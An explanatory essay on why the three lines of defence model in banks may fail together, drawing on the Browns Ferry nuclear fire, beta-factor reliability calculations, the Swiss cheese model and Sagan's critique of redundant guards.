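# Correlated failure in the three lines model and the trouble with the word "defence"

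## The three lines model and the claim that its lines are independent

The three lines model divides responsibility for risk inside an organisation. The managers who run the business form the first line and answer for the risks they take. Risk management and compliance departments form the second line, which sets limits on the first and challenges its decisions. Internal audit forms the third line, which examines how the rest of the organisation works and reports its findings to the board. Most banks and insurers use the model, as do many other large companies. Until 2020 the Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body, called it the "three lines of defence", and some regulators still do.

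The model's older name, "three lines of defence", suggests that a danger that gets past one line will meet another. How much protection the lines give depends on whether they fail separately or together. Critics argue that they tend to fail together, because the people in all three work for the same chief executive and often rely on the same figures. They also argue that the word "defence" hides this from the boards and regulators who depend on the model. The dispute developed in banking, but it matters to any organisation that responds to a risk by adding another layer of checking, which now includes AI laboratories.

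### One product, three lines

Suppose a bank wants to sell a five-year savings deposit that pays customers part of any rise in the stock market and guarantees them at least their money back. The guarantee could cost the bank a lot, and customers may misunderstand what they are buying.

The first line consists of the product team, the sales staff and the traders who hedge the guarantee by buying positions that gain value when it becomes expensive. They design and price the deposit, decide how much of it to sell and check each sale as it happens. Arndorfer and Minto (2015), in *The “four lines of defence model” for financial institutions*, a paper for the Bank for International Settlements, explain that the basic controls belong here because these employees handle the transactions every day and can see a weakness soonest. The same employees earn the bank's revenue, so under the model they have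 to both sell the product and limit their own selling.

Before the launch, a validation team in the second line tests the pricing model, the risk department caps the total guarantee the bank may take on, and compliance officers read the sales brochure. After the launch, the second line monitors whether sales stay under the cap. The chief risk officer, who heads the risk department, usually reports to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee.

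Internal auditors, who have no part in designing or approving the deposit, rank the bank's activities by risk once a year. If the deposit ranks high, they examine whether the validation took place, whether anyone breached the cap and whether the second line noticed. They report to the board's audit committee, and their head can meet the board without senior management present. They give the board assurance, a reasoned statement that risks and controls are in the state management claims. Their checks are periodic, so a badly priced deposit may be on sale for a year before an auditor looks at it.

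The board sits above the three lines. External auditors and government supervisors stand outside the bank altogether.

Firms draw the boundaries between the lines in different places. *The practice of Risk Oversight since the Global Financial Crisis* (Zhivitskaya, 2015), a doctoral thesis based on 61 interviews and 17 weeks inside financial institutions in London, compares the diagrams that the four biggest audit firms published. PwC put human resources in the first line, while KPMG put it in the second and counted external auditors in the third. Zhivitskaya also found that none of the first-line employees she talked to called themselves "the first line", and many did not know what the phrase meant, while risk and audit staff used it all the time. Interviewees quoted in the magazine Enterprise Risk (2020) similarly said that people in the business "just got on with" their work.

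### Origins and spread

Nobody has established who invented the model. Zhivitskaya found suggestions that the phrase came from the military or from sport, but no conclusive evidence. In 1999 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, described four forms of oversight much like the later model, but did not use its name. Zhivitskaya found the earliest reference to the model in the papers of the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator, in a 2003 document. The FSA reported that a number of firms already used three lines, each of which "reported into different executive management". An FSA review of operational risk that year drew on 22 firms, according to the trade report *Op risk still at an early stage, says FSA*. Firms therefore seem to have adopted the model before regulators asked for it, and independence seems to have meant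 separate bosses from the start.

The model was not yet widely discussed. The chairman of one bank's risk committee told Zhivitskaya that he had worked in banking for 12 or 13 years before he heard much about it, in 2007 or 2008. The financial crisis changed that. In Britain, the Walker review of 2009 recommended that banks set up board risk committees. The Basel Committee then made the model a key part of its 2011 principles for managing operational risk, as *Three lines of defence model comes under attack* recounts, and the Institute of Internal Auditors published its own version in 2013. Practice changed in at least one investment bank, where the chief risk officer had reported to the head of a business before the crisis. By 2012, when Zhivitskaya worked there as an observer, he reported to the chief executive and to the risk committee, which the bank had to consult about his pay.

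*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022), which adapts the model to AI companies, collects the figures on adoption. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. In a 2021 survey of 415 heads of audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, the share was 88% overall and 96% among financial institutions. Both surveys asked auditors, whose profession promotes the model, and a firm can claim to follow it based on an organisation chart, so the figures are better evidence of how many firms have adopted the vocabulary than of how they work. Still, Salimbeni (2025) notes in *The Three Lines of Defence* that regulators around the world treat the model as expected practice. It also remains in use. GRIP's *Evolving the three lines of defense* (2026) reports a July 2026 discussion about how to modernise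 it among senior audit and control officers from NatWest, Standard Chartered, Barclays and Deutsche Bank.

### Two kinds of independence

When regulators call the second or third line independent, they usually mean organisational independence, in which a function is separated from the people it checks by reporting line, budget and authority. A risk officer has this independence if the head of sales cannot overrule her, cut her staff or set her bonus.

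Statistical independence is a different property, which two lines have when the failure of one makes the failure of the other neither more nor less likely. It depends on the pattern of failures over many cases, so no organisation chart can guarantee it. In the savings deposit example, the traders estimate the cost of the guarantee from a price history that contains no severe crash, and the validation team tests their model against the same history. A year later the auditors confirm that the validation took place and followed the bank's procedure. The three groups have separate bosses and budgets, and each has done its job as the manual describes, but they have all missed the danger for the same reason. A single condition that defeats several barriers at once is called a common cause. Lines have correlated failures when, for this or any other reason, they fail together more often than they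 would if they were statistically independent.

Organisational independence helps by weakening one common cause of failure, the pressure a single boss can put on everyone, but it does not change the lines' shared data, training and assumptions.

Some invented numbers illustrate how much the difference matters. Suppose each line misses 10% of dangerous products. If the misses are statistically independent, the probability that all three lines miss the same dangerous product is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or one in a thousand.

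Now suppose that some shared condition, such as the misleading price history, is present 5% of the time and defeats every line whenever it is present. To keep the comparison fair, each line must still fail 10% of the time overall. Write *c* for the probability of the shared condition, *p* for a line's overall failure rate and *q* for its failure rate when the condition is absent. Then *p* = *c* + (1 − *c*)*q*, and with *c* at 5% and *p* at 10%, *q* comes to 0.05 / 0.95, or about 5.3%. The probability that *n* lines all fail is

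*c* + (1 − *c*)*q*ⁿ.

For three lines that is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³, or about 5.01%. Joint failure is now about fifty times more likely, although each line alone is as reliable as before. A fourth line of the same kind lowers the figure only from 5.01% to 5.00%. Because *c* is a separate term in the sum, adding more lines cannot bring the result below 5%.

| Shared condition | Each line fails | Three lines fail together | Four lines fail together |
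|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0.10% | 0.01% |
| Present 1% of the time, defeats every line | 10% | 1.07% | 1.01% |
| Present 5% of the time, defeats each line half the time | 10% | 0.67% | 0.32% |
| Present 5% of the time, defeats every line | 10% | 5.01% | 5.00% |

A board that tested each line separately would find a 10% failure rate in every row and could not tell the rows apart. The rows differ only in how often a line misses a product that the earlier lines have also missed. In the bottom row, the second line misses about 53% of the products the first line missed, and the third misses about 95% of the products the first two both missed.

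Real conditions are seldom all-or-nothing, and the third row shows an intermediate case. If the misleading price history fools each group only half the time, and they fall for it separately, joint failure is about seven times as likely as it would be under independence, instead of fifty times, and a fourth line still halves the probability. Dependence can also help the bank. Arndorfer and Minto describe second-line staff who pick out units with unusual staff turnover or many errors for closer review. A second line that looks hardest where the first is weakest could fail alongside it less often than independence would predict. So the critics have to show that the connections between the lines are strong and harmful, not just that they exist.

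### The critics' case

Pay is the most obvious candidate for a common cause. Arndorfer and Minto point out that banks have rewarded first-line employees for revenue much more than for control. Their main example is UBS, the Swiss bank that came close to collapse after its losses on American mortgages in 2007. Its investment bank built up large positions in mortgage securities, while reports to top management diluted the information, so management did not see the true exposure. A bonus scheme that rewards growth in the first line weakens only that line, but it becomes a common cause of failure if the people who check the traders gain from the same growth.

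Zhivitskaya came across such a scheme at an insurer. Bonuses for first- and second-line staff depended partly on their own performance and partly on the company's financial results, often in equal parts. Internal auditors' bonuses had no company component, because the firm did not want them to lose money by uncovering a problem that would hurt the results. A new chief risk officer decided that risk staff faced the same conflict and removed the company component from their bonuses too. One senior employee thought this was a mistake, arguing that good challenge from the risk department improves the company's returns and that its staff should share in them. The insurer had found a common cause and removed it, though Zhivitskaya notes elsewhere in the thesis that chief risk officers are typically still paid in shares or options.

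Most second-line risk departments report formally to the board, Arndorfer and Minto write, but they deal daily with senior management, and over the years risk officers may come to see things as the risk-takers do. Zhivitskaya similarly writes of the whole structure that "the independence may not be as real as it looks", since all the units ultimately report to the chief executive.

A fully independent risk officer may also know too little to challenge the first line. Pay and seniority remain higher in the first line, and Arndorfer and Minto doubt that banks can attract enough able people to check complex models and hard-to-value assets. They cite Jérôme Kerviel, a trader at the French bank Société Générale, who held unauthorised positions for more than a year before the bank uncovered them in 2008. The back office and the risk control departments inquired several times into irregularities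 in his trades, but Kerviel lied to them and no one pressed him hard enough. The checkers lacked the expertise or the standing to challenge him. They also relied on him for their evidence, which would make any number of inquiries fail together.

Intuitively, the case for correlation looks strongest where the lines rely on the same information, and Zhivitskaya's fieldwork supports it. A senior employee of the insurer told her that the model breaks down when the first line is much more powerful than the second, or when the risk managers do not realise that "they are seeing only what the first line chooses to show them". This is one practitioner's account, and she does not present it as a measured finding. Her own observations concern the next stage, when small teams condense the firm's risk data for the board. At an investment bank that made very large losses on American mortgage securities,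 a later review found that directors had seen exposures only after hedges were subtracted, and the hedges covered nothing worse than a modest fall in prices. Anyone in any line who started from the net figure would have erred in the same direction. Automation may add to the problem. *Unpicking the three lines*, from the English chartered accountants' institute ICAEW, reports that software now often performs second-line compliance checks continuously and alongside the first line. If both lines draw on one data feed, an error in it reaches both.

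Arndorfer and Minto's last criticism is that internal audit can only find problems in the areas its annual risk assessment selects. Their evidence here supports the claim of correlated failure less than it first appears to. UBS's auditors examined the critical mortgage desk and found weaknesses in its controls, but then took months to finalise the report. The third line had seen something that top management had not, and it failed because it was slow. All three lines can fail for different reasons, and Arndorfer and Minto, who are concerned with organisational independence, do not try to distinguish that possibility from a common cause.

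Davies and Zhivitskaya (2018), in *Three Lines of Defence*, also argue that the model may create a false sense of security, because spreading responsibility for risk over several groups leaves each of them less accountable. A British parliamentary commission had already written in 2013 of a "wholly misplaced sense of security" in the banks. If this is right, the existence of the other lines is itself a common cause of failure. The trader takes less care because the risk department will check, the risk department takes less care because audit will check, and the board takes less care because all three have signed off. This mechanism is plausible even if everyone involved is honest and competent, and it would get worse as lines are added. But the argument for it rests on interviews and the commission's judgement, not on measurements of how much care people take with and without a line behind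 them.

As a remedy, Arndorfer and Minto propose a fourth line, made up of external auditors and bank supervisors working closely with internal audit. If this line also failed 10% of the time but the shared condition had no effect on it, it would be worth having, because joint failure would drop from 5.01% to 0.50%. But Arndorfer and Minto also welcome guidance from the US Federal Reserve that encourages its examiners to "rely on the work performed by internal auditors". Using another line's work in place of one's own checking avoids a great deal of duplicated effort, but it also passes on the third line's mistakes to the fourth. The closer the cooperation, the more carefully supervisors would have to choose which facts to establish for themselves.

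### The defence of the model

Practitioners disagree about the model, and some are ambivalent themselves. The trade article *The three lines of defence* reports that the same senior risk managers at one London conference called it both "perfect" and "hugely flawed". One risk committee chair told Zhivitskaya that it was "probably the least worst" arrangement available.

In *Whose Line Is It Anyway?*, a 2015 note from the consultancy Oliver Wyman, Daisley, McGuire and colleagues make the fullest case that the model's users are at fault. They argue that firms adopt the model without believing in it, and that poor results then confirm their doubts. They find its underlying principles hard to dispute. People who gain from a risk should answer for it. Because such people tend towards optimism and short-term thinking, someone with nothing to gain should challenge them, and somebody else should check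 that the challenge is happening. But firms, they say, never work out what this means for a particular process. Among the symptoms Daisley and colleagues see in clients are one team that claims to cover all three lines, job descriptions that never mention the model, and a risk department so busy with new capital rules that it has not looked closely at the loan portfolio, the firm's largest risk, for some time.

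They recommend that a firm start from each risk and write down who takes it, who challenges it and who reviews the challenge, instead of giving each department a label. The firm should also make sure that the challengers' independence extends to their pay, and periodically test how rigorous the challenge is. Done thoroughly, this would remove several of the common causes on the critics' list, and would have caught the insurer's bonus problem. The critics' best-known examples come from banks where the second line was so weak or deferential that it hardly existed, and it is unfair to blame the model for those failures.

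Daisley and colleagues agree with the critics more than the title of their note suggests. They too warn of a "false sense of security" when a board hears that the three lines are in place and they are not. They are also consultants who advise on implementation, and the claim that the model works when firms implement it properly is hard to refute, because almost any failure can be blamed on poor implementation afterwards. The claim would be more convincing if there were a way to test for proper implementation before a failure, and their list of symptoms is a start on such a test.

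Schuett defends the model on other grounds. He takes the published criticisms seriously but concludes that they "do not put into question the model as a whole". He argues that each identifies a weakness a firm can address, that the model has improved in response to criticism, and that the rival schemes with four or five lines are more complicated without being clearly better. He thinks it is more useful to ask how to implement the model effectively, because its effect on risk probably depends more on implementation than on anything else. *3 Lines Model and Risk Register* (2023), published by FMSB, a standards body for financial markets, similarly calls the model "a force for good" because it drew attention to checks and balances, but concedes that it also contributed to siloed knowledge.

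More effort at implementation will not remove the trade-off between the second line's expertise and its independence. Second-line staff who sit with the traders learn how the business works and find out sooner what is going on, but they also come to depend on the traders' explanations. The bank Zhivitskaya observed tried to get both benefits by placing some risk managers on the trading floor and others in a central department. The central staff were supposed to visit every week, but most of the people she asked said they did not always find the time. Barnett Waddingham's *Three lines of defence model*, a consultancy's commentary, describes the same trade-off in placing risk professionals in business units. Distance protects the second line from the first line's assumptions but reduces its expertise, which critics already found lacking. A firm can choose how close to keep its second line to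 the business, and different products may call for different choices.

### Missing studies and unseen successes

Comparing firms that use the model well with firms that use it badly or not at all could help settle the matter, but as of December 2022 Schuett could find no high-quality study of whether the model reduces risk. Davies and Zhivitskaya had called its effectiveness "untested" four years earlier. Schuett's finding may be out of date, since research has continued, including a multi-method analysis of the revised model by Seidenfuss, Young and Datwani in 2023.

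The closest evidence Schuett found concerns internal audit alone. A survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany compared audited business units with unaudited ones, and managers of the audited units perceived a greater decline in risk. The sample was small, and the survey measured only perceptions. Other studies link internal audit to stronger controls and to the detection of fraud. A study of the 500 largest Danish companies found that those which adhered more closely to first- and second-line practices had better financial results, but this doesn't show that they had lower risk, and prosperous companies may be able to afford more risk staff. None of these studies measured how often the lines fail together. Schuett suggests that better studies are scarce because researchers cannot assign companies to governance structures at random, and because firms implement the model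 in so many ways that it is hard to say what a study would be comparing.

The remaining evidence is the scandals, which are a biased sample. Barnett Waddingham notes in its commentary that the industry hears only stories of things going wrong, and mentions HBOS, a British bank that backed the model and became notorious for its risk management. When a product manager drops a bad idea, or a risk officer blocks it, there is usually no loss and nothing to report.

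A long list of public scandals in which all three lines failed is no evidence that the lines are correlated. Suppose the invented bank considers 1,000 dangerous products. If its lines are statistically independent, one product gets past all three. If they share the condition that defeats them all 5% of the time, 50 do. Outsiders learn only about the products that got through, and in either case every one of those got past all three lines. The bank's internal records would be evidence, because they also cover the products that the lines stopped. The first line misses 100 of the 1,000 products in both cases. The second line then misses 10 of those 100 if the lines are independent and about 53 if they share the condition.

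Investigators can still learn from a well-documented scandal why the three lines failed. They may trace each failure to a separate mistake, in which case the lines may have failed together through bad luck or general weakness. But if they find the same bonus scheme or false figure behind all three failures, they have found a common cause that a bank can look for elsewhere.

Successes leave less evidence. Zhivitskaya describes one at a global insurer, which she does not name, that wanted to sell more policies with a guarantee linked to the stock market, much like the savings deposit above. The local managers and their own risk managers were satisfied with the balance of risk and return. The board's risk committee was not, because it thought affordable hedges would leave some of the risk uncovered, and regulators had also raised concerns. The board restricted sales on the committee's recommendation.

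## Defence in depth, the Browns Ferry fire and the Swiss cheese model

Nuclear engineers used the idea behind the three lines long before banks did. They call it defence in depth, which means placing several barriers between a hazard and harm so that no single failure is enough to cause an accident. AI alignment researchers have since borrowed the term. Nuclear accidents are useful to study because regulators publish detailed accounts of them, and because physical facts, such as the route of a cable, are easier to establish than a risk officer's reasons for staying silent.

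### Five levels of defence

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets international standards for nuclear safety, divides defence in depth into five levels. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, gives their aims as follows:

1. Prevent departures from normal operation.
2. Detect departures and bring them under control.
3. Use safety systems and procedures to prevent damage to the reactor core.
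4. Limit the consequences of accidents.
5. Limit the radiological consequences.

Careful construction belongs to level 1, emergency cooling to level 3 and evacuation of the surrounding area to level 5. Within a level, designers usually install spare copies of important equipment, a practice called redundancy. The IAEA applies defence in depth to organisational and behavioural measures as well as to equipment, so risk managers did not have to change the principle much to cover departments.

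The IAEA's design standard, *SSR-2/1 (Rev. 1) Safety of Nuclear Power Plants*, requires the levels to be independent as far as is practicable, so that a failure at one level does not weaken the others. This is closer to statistical independence than what bank regulators usually ask for, which concerns who reports to whom rather than whether a fault can spread from one level to the next or affect two at once.

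The levels cannot be completely independent because they protect a single plant with one site and one operating crew. Slides from an IAEA conference likewise state that severe-accident equipment should be independent "to extent practicable" of the equipment for more frequent accidents. According to IAEA (2016), the guidance on applying the standard, the current edition takes account of the 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan. A tsunami there flooded emergency generators and switchboards that should have backed each other up.

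The IAEA's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) sets out a method for finding such weaknesses in advance. For each level, the assessor lists the challenges that could defeat a safety function and the mechanisms that could cause each one. A mechanism that appears under several levels may be a common cause of failure.

### The fire at Browns Ferry

Browns Ferry is a nuclear plant in Alabama that belongs to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a power company owned by the US government. On 22 March 1975, Units 1 and 2 were running and a third reactor was under construction. The two running units shared a control room. The cable spreading room was beneath it, where cables from the control panels fan out to pumps, valves and instruments all over the plant.

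The designers had split each unit's electrical system into two divisions. Either division alone could shut the reactor down and keep it safe, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Safety Evaluation by the Division of Operating Reactors* (1976), which assessed the damage and the repairs.

Workers had opened a seal in the wall between the cable spreading room and the Unit 1 reactor building to pull more cables through. The plant kept the air pressure slightly higher on the spreading-room side, so any gap in the wall created a draught. To find gaps, the workers held a candle next to a temporary seal and watched the flame. The seal was made of polyurethane foam, which the NRC's *Bulletin 75-04A* (1975) describes as highly combustible, and it caught fire at about 12:20 pm. The workers tried to put out the flames on their side, apparently without realising that the draught was spreading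 the fire on the other side.

In the spreading room the fire damaged only a few feet of cable. In the reactor building it burned through an area of about 40 by 20 feet, densely packed with cables, including trays from both divisions within a single 15-foot zone. As the insulation burned off, wires touched each other and their metal trays, and pumps, valves and blowers lost their control power. TVA later listed 1,611 cables as damaged or assumed damaged.

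NRC's *Cable Tray Fire Causes Extensive Damage at Browns Ferry* reports that about 20 minutes after the fire started, Unit 1 operators noticed the controls behaving oddly, especially those for the emergency core cooling system, which supplies water when the normal supply fails. Nuclear Engineering International adds that panel lights gave false indications while circuits in both divisions were failing.

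An operator shut the reactor down at 12:51. Three minutes later the electrical boards that powered its cooling equipment failed. A reactor keeps giving off heat after shutdown, and the water around the fuel boils away unless someone replaces it. At about 1:00 the valves on the main steam lines closed automatically. Steam could no longer reach the condenser, which normally turns it back into water, and the steam-driven pumps that feed the reactor stopped. The fire had also affected the two main emergency systems for pumping in water at high pressure. CCNR, a Canadian campaign group, quotes a Unit 1 operator who at one point found that his only source of water was the control rod drive pump, which normally serves the mechanism that moves the control rods.

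Other pumps still worked, but they could add water only when the reactor's pressure was low. At 1:20 the operators opened relief valves by remote control to release steam and lower the pressure. The water level, normally 5.08 metres above the fuel, fell during this time but stayed at least 1.22 metres above it. A condensate booster pump, part of the ordinary plant rather than the emergency system, then refilled the reactor. At about 6:00 pm the relief valves lost their compressed air and closed. The pressure rose, and the booster pump could not push water in until the operators regained control of the valves at 9:50. Normal shutdown cooling returned the next morning, at either 4:30 or 9:10 (the NRC's account gives both times).

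People who know the plant disagree about how close it came to disaster. NRC staff concluded that adequate cooling was available throughout, and they listed other options the operators never had to try, such as using pumps from Unit 2 through a cross-connecting pipe. Lochbaum (2016) writes in *Nuclear Plant Accidents* that the fire "brought the Unit 1 reactor close to meltdown". Lochbaum, a nuclear engineer who started work at Browns Ferry in 1980, heard from colleagues how they had rolled spools of cable across open ground to restore power to vital equipment.

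In both accounts, the fire disabled emergency equipment in the two divisions, and ordinary equipment and improvisation kept the fuel covered. Several of the NRC's unused options would have required someone to realign valves by hand or fit a spare length of pipe. The remaining margin therefore depended heavily on what people thought of and had time to do.

The fire also affected more than one level of defence. When the steam valves closed, Unit 1 lost its normal way of shedding heat just as it was losing its emergency cooling. The two divisions would have looked separate on an electrical diagram, and only someone who knew where the cables ran could have seen that one fire might reach both. Lochbaum concludes more generally that a common cause can defeat multiple barriers.

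### The separation rules

After the fire, TVA looked for other shared weaknesses and found one in the fire-fighting system. The power cables for all the electric fire pumps ran through one tunnel, so a fire there could have disabled every one of them. Additional electric pumps would have been little help if their cables had used the same tunnel. TVA proposed to add a diesel-driven pump at another location with a different source of water.

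NRC staff grouped the remedies under three headings: preventing fires, keeping a fire from damaging redundant equipment, and detecting and extinguishing fires quickly. They wrote that the plant could not rely completely on any of these. NRC's *Supplement No. 1 to the Safety Evaluation* (1976) also increased oversight by requiring an independent fire inspection every year and an audit by an outside consultant every three years.

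NRC's *The Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant Fire of 1975 Knowledge Management Digest* (2014) traces the national rules that followed, from guidance in 1976 to binding regulations in 1980. Under those regulations, when two redundant sets of shutdown cables share a fire area outside the reactor's containment, the operator has to protect them in one of three ways:

- a barrier between them that can withstand fire for three hours;
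- at least 20 feet of horizontal distance with nothing combustible in between, together with fire detectors and automatic suppression;
- a one-hour barrier around one set, together with detectors and automatic suppression.

Regulators had already considered separation. In February 1974, a year before the fire, the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, issued guidance on the physical independence of electrical systems. But Browns Ferry had received its construction permit in 1966. In *Recommendations Related to Browns Ferry Fire*, the report of an NRC review group, Collins, Levine and colleagues (1976) caution that much of what seemed evident after the fire had not been evident earlier.

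Operators have found the rules hard to follow. An NRC document describes one operator's request to be excused from the 20-foot distance because redundant cooling-water cables ran 6 to 9 feet apart along a corridor for about 180 feet. According to another NRC document, TVA engineers later found a separation error at Browns Ferry itself. It was made during repairs after the fire, the best-known common-cause failure in the industry. A cable for the high-pressure injection system, which forces water into a reactor at full pressure, lay too close to a cable for the system that automatically lowers the pressure. A fire that damaged both cables could have removed two alternative ways of getting water to the fuel.

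As late as 2010, Dalton reported in *NRC Makes Final Decision On Browns Ferry And St. Lucie Violations* that the NRC had classed a fire-protection problem at Browns Ferry as having substantial safety significance. Separation seems to need continuing maintenance because each repair or new cable can undo it.

### How much a shared cause costs

Reliability engineers quantify shared causes of failure with a simple method called the beta-factor model, which the American engineer Karl Fleming proposed in the mid-1970s. Suppose two identical pumps each fail with probability *Q* when needed. A share β of those failures comes from causes that disable both pumps at once, such as a manufacturing flaw or a mistake a technician repeats on both during maintenance. The remaining share, 1 − β, comes from causes that affect only one pump.

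Both pumps can fail in two ways. A common cause can disable them together, with probability β*Q*, or each can fail for its own reasons, with probability (1 − β)*Q* multiplied by itself. The probability of joint failure is therefore approximately

β*Q* + ((1 − β)*Q*)².

With *Q* = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the first term is 0.001 and the second is 0.000081. The sum is about 0.0011, compared with 0.0001 if the pumps failed independently. A common cause behind a tenth of each pump's failures makes joint failure about eleven times as likely.

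The calculation has the same structure as the one for the bank's three lines, where the shared condition caused half of each line's failures, so β was 0.5. The engineers' version also helps decide where to spend money. Suppose better maintenance halves the failures that affect one pump alone. The probability of joint failure then falls by about 6%, from 0.00108 to 0.00102. Halving the common-cause failures instead would cut it by about 46%, to 0.00058. Yet a manager who tested each pump separately would much prefer the first programme, because it cuts a pump's failure rate from 1% to 0.55%, whereas the second cuts it only to 0.95%.

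Analysts estimate β from operating records of how often several components failed together. They generally use it for causes too obscure or numerous to list, and model known hazards such as fires and floods separately. The model assumes that a common cause disables every component, which overstates the danger when some would survive. Engineers have developed more detailed versions for larger groups of components.

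None of this gives a bank or an AI laboratory a value for β. The nuclear industry has decades of records on large numbers of similar pumps and valves, but a company has only one risk department, and its managers may disagree about what counts as a failure.

### Reason's slices of cheese

James Reason, a British psychologist, created the best-known picture of layered barriers. He set out the underlying theory in his book *Human Error* (1990) and developed it in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997). *Human error* (Reason, 2000), a short medical article, is the most widely read version and compares an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. The slices may be alarms, automatic shutdowns, trained people or procedures. Each has holes that open, close and move about, and an accident happens when holes in all the slices line up for a moment and a hazard passes through.

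Many readers will conclude from this picture that accidents are coincidences. If the holes are placed at random, the slices behave like statistically independent lines, and each new slice makes a clear path through all of them far less likely. A board that thinks of its lines this way has good reason to add another.

Reason's explanation of where the holes come from, however, implies that holes in different slices can share a cause. Some result from active failures, the slips and violations of people in direct contact with the system. Others result from latent conditions, weaknesses that designers, builders, managers and procedure writers create through their decisions. These may stay hidden for years until something triggers them. They can provoke errors by leaving staff tired, rushed or badly equipped, and they can create lasting gaps in the defences. A single budget cut, for example, could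 leave operators overworked, inspections overdue and alarms unrepaired, opening holes in three slices at once.

Browns Ferry fits this account well. The candle was an active failure, and the routing of both divisions through one small area was a latent condition. That routing put holes in both slices at the same place, so any sufficiently large fire in the area would get through both. Active failures can also make holes in several slices. In Reason's own example, the 1986 accident at Chernobyl, one crew with one aim broke the plant's rules and switched off one safety system after another within hours.

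Reason's theory explains how correlated failure arises, but the usual drawing shows the holes without the decisions that made them. Reason also offers no equivalent of β, so two people can accept everything he wrote and still disagree about whether a fourth slice is worth paying for.

There is also some confusion about what a slice is. Wiegmann, Wood and colleagues, who restate the theory for health care, describe four levels: unsafe acts, the preconditions for them, supervision and organisational influences. These levels are hardly separate barriers, since poor supervision helps create the preconditions for unsafe acts. If the slices are levels of this kind, holes in one partly cause holes in the next, so it was never sensible to assume that the slices were independent.

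In a survey published in 2005, Thomas Perneger showed the Swiss cheese diagram, with some labels hidden, to people who work on quality and safety in health care. He asked them what a slice, a hole and the arrow stood for. The 85 respondents who said they knew the model well or quite well agreed with his reading on about 15 of 23 points, compared with the 11 or 12 expected from guessing. His reading was not the only defensible one, and the respondents were volunteers. Still, if a company's trained specialists disagree about what the holes are, they may find it hard to agree on how to close them.

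Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, makes a more basic objection in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). She argues that models of this type treat an accident as a chain of failures, and so miss the conditions that affect the whole system. Her examples include the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, where several protective devices were out of action on the same night. The plant's owners had been cutting costs, and its maintenance and safety practices had deteriorated generally. Anyone who multiplied the devices' separate failure rates would have ignored these shared conditions and concluded that such a combination was almost impossible.

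Reason could accept this example, because cost-cutting is a latent condition. Leveson's other main point is harder to fit into his model. She argues that interactions between components can cause an accident even when every component does what its designers intended. It is then unclear where an investigator should look for a hole. The savings deposit whose three groups of checkers all relied on the same price history is a similar case. An inspector who visited those groups one at a time might have found nothing wrong.

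The model's defenders reply that critics ask too much of it. In a 2006 review for Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, Reason, Erik Hollnagel and Jean Pariès presented the model mainly as a way of explaining accidents and warned against taking it too literally. *Good and Bad Reasons* (2020), by Justin Larouzée and Jean-Christophe Le Coze, reviews the model's history and its critics. It traces part of the model to Reason's work with the nuclear engineer John Wreathall and discusses complaints that the model is too simple and too linear. It concludes that the model remains useful because the theory behind it considers the whole system and people in hazardous industries continue to use it.

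These replies defend Reason's theory persuasively. They defend the picture less well, because a device for communication should be judged by what people take from it. A version in which one long skewer makes the same hole in several slices would be no harder to understand, and it would stop readers from multiplying the layers' chances of failure as if they were independent.

### When another guard makes things worse

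In the calculations so far, an extra barrier at worst adds little protection. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, argues in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that it can do harm. He was writing after the attacks of September 2001, when experts were urging the US government to post more guards at nuclear sites. He identified three ways the extra guards could reduce security.

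An added component can itself bring down the system, which Sagan calls common-mode error. In security, the obvious danger is a guard who helps thieves. If one guard in a thousand would do so, a site with 50 guards has about a 5% chance of employing at least one such guard, and a site with 100 has almost a 10% chance. Such a guard knows the others' routines and may be able to defeat them all. Unlike an added pump in the beta-factor model, an added guard can be the common cause of failure.

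People may also leave the work to each other, which is called "social shirking". Suppose a single checker misses 10% of dangerous products, and the company hires a second. If both relax and their mistakes are statistically independent, the pair will perform worse than the original checker did alone once each misses more than about 32%, because 0.32 × 0.32 is slightly more than 0.10. If a shared condition also defeats both of them 5% of the time, the threshold falls to about 27%. Careful professionals are unlikely to become three times as careless because they gained a colleague, so for two checkers, shirking seems more likely to reduce the benefit of the second checker than to make the pair worse than one.

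The third mechanism is overcompensation, in which the people a barrier protects feel safer and take greater risks. This is especially troublesome when they overestimate how independent the barriers are. A bank whose first line misses 10% of dangerous products might add a second line and expect both to miss only 1%. It could then approve nearly ten times as many dangerous products and still expect fewer to get through than before. But if the shared condition is present 5% of the time, the two lines will together miss about 5.3%, and more dangerous products will get through than before once the bank approves about twice as many.

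Matthew Bunn, a specialist in nuclear security, agreed in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004) that guards are unlike redundant machines because they affect each other's performance. He extended the argument to almost any decision about how many people to assign to a safety-critical task. That would include decisions about staffing a risk department or an audit team. George Apostolakis, a nuclear engineer, objected in *Redundancy and nuclear security* (2004) that redundancy as Sagan discussed it has little relevance to nuclear security, and recommended an approach based on assessing the risk of terrorism.

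There is little evidence on either side. Bunn describes Sagan's analysis as theoretical. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) later used a computer simulation to add guards to a simple security system, and supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including the one on common-mode error. A simulation can show that a mechanism is coherent and roughly when it would matter, but its results depend on how strongly the programmer makes the guards influence each other. Sagan's argument is therefore best taken as a list of things to check before adding people, not as a reason to assume that one checker is better than two.

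### Where the comparison with cables fails

Oversight functions can share a hidden dependency, as the two divisions at Browns Ferry did. An electrical diagram would not have shown that cables from both divisions ran through the same small area, and an organisation chart will not show that the risk department and the auditors use the same spreadsheet. In both settings, someone has to trace the route from the source to each barrier. It also helps to separate the barriers from a known cause of failure, as the NRC did with fire and the insurer in Zhivitskaya's study did with bonuses.

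Separation is much harder to measure between people. An inspector can check 20 feet with a tape measure and can test whether a wall withstands fire for three hours. A regulator can check a risk officer's reporting line and budget, but these measure organisational independence and are little evidence of whether she believes the same things as the traders.

Engineers also try to keep redundant divisions from affecting each other at all, but no company could run its lines that way. The second line has to ask the first what it is doing. Through that contact, it can pick up the traders' assumptions but also learn of problems that no report contains, so the contact can raise or lower the chance that both lines fail together.

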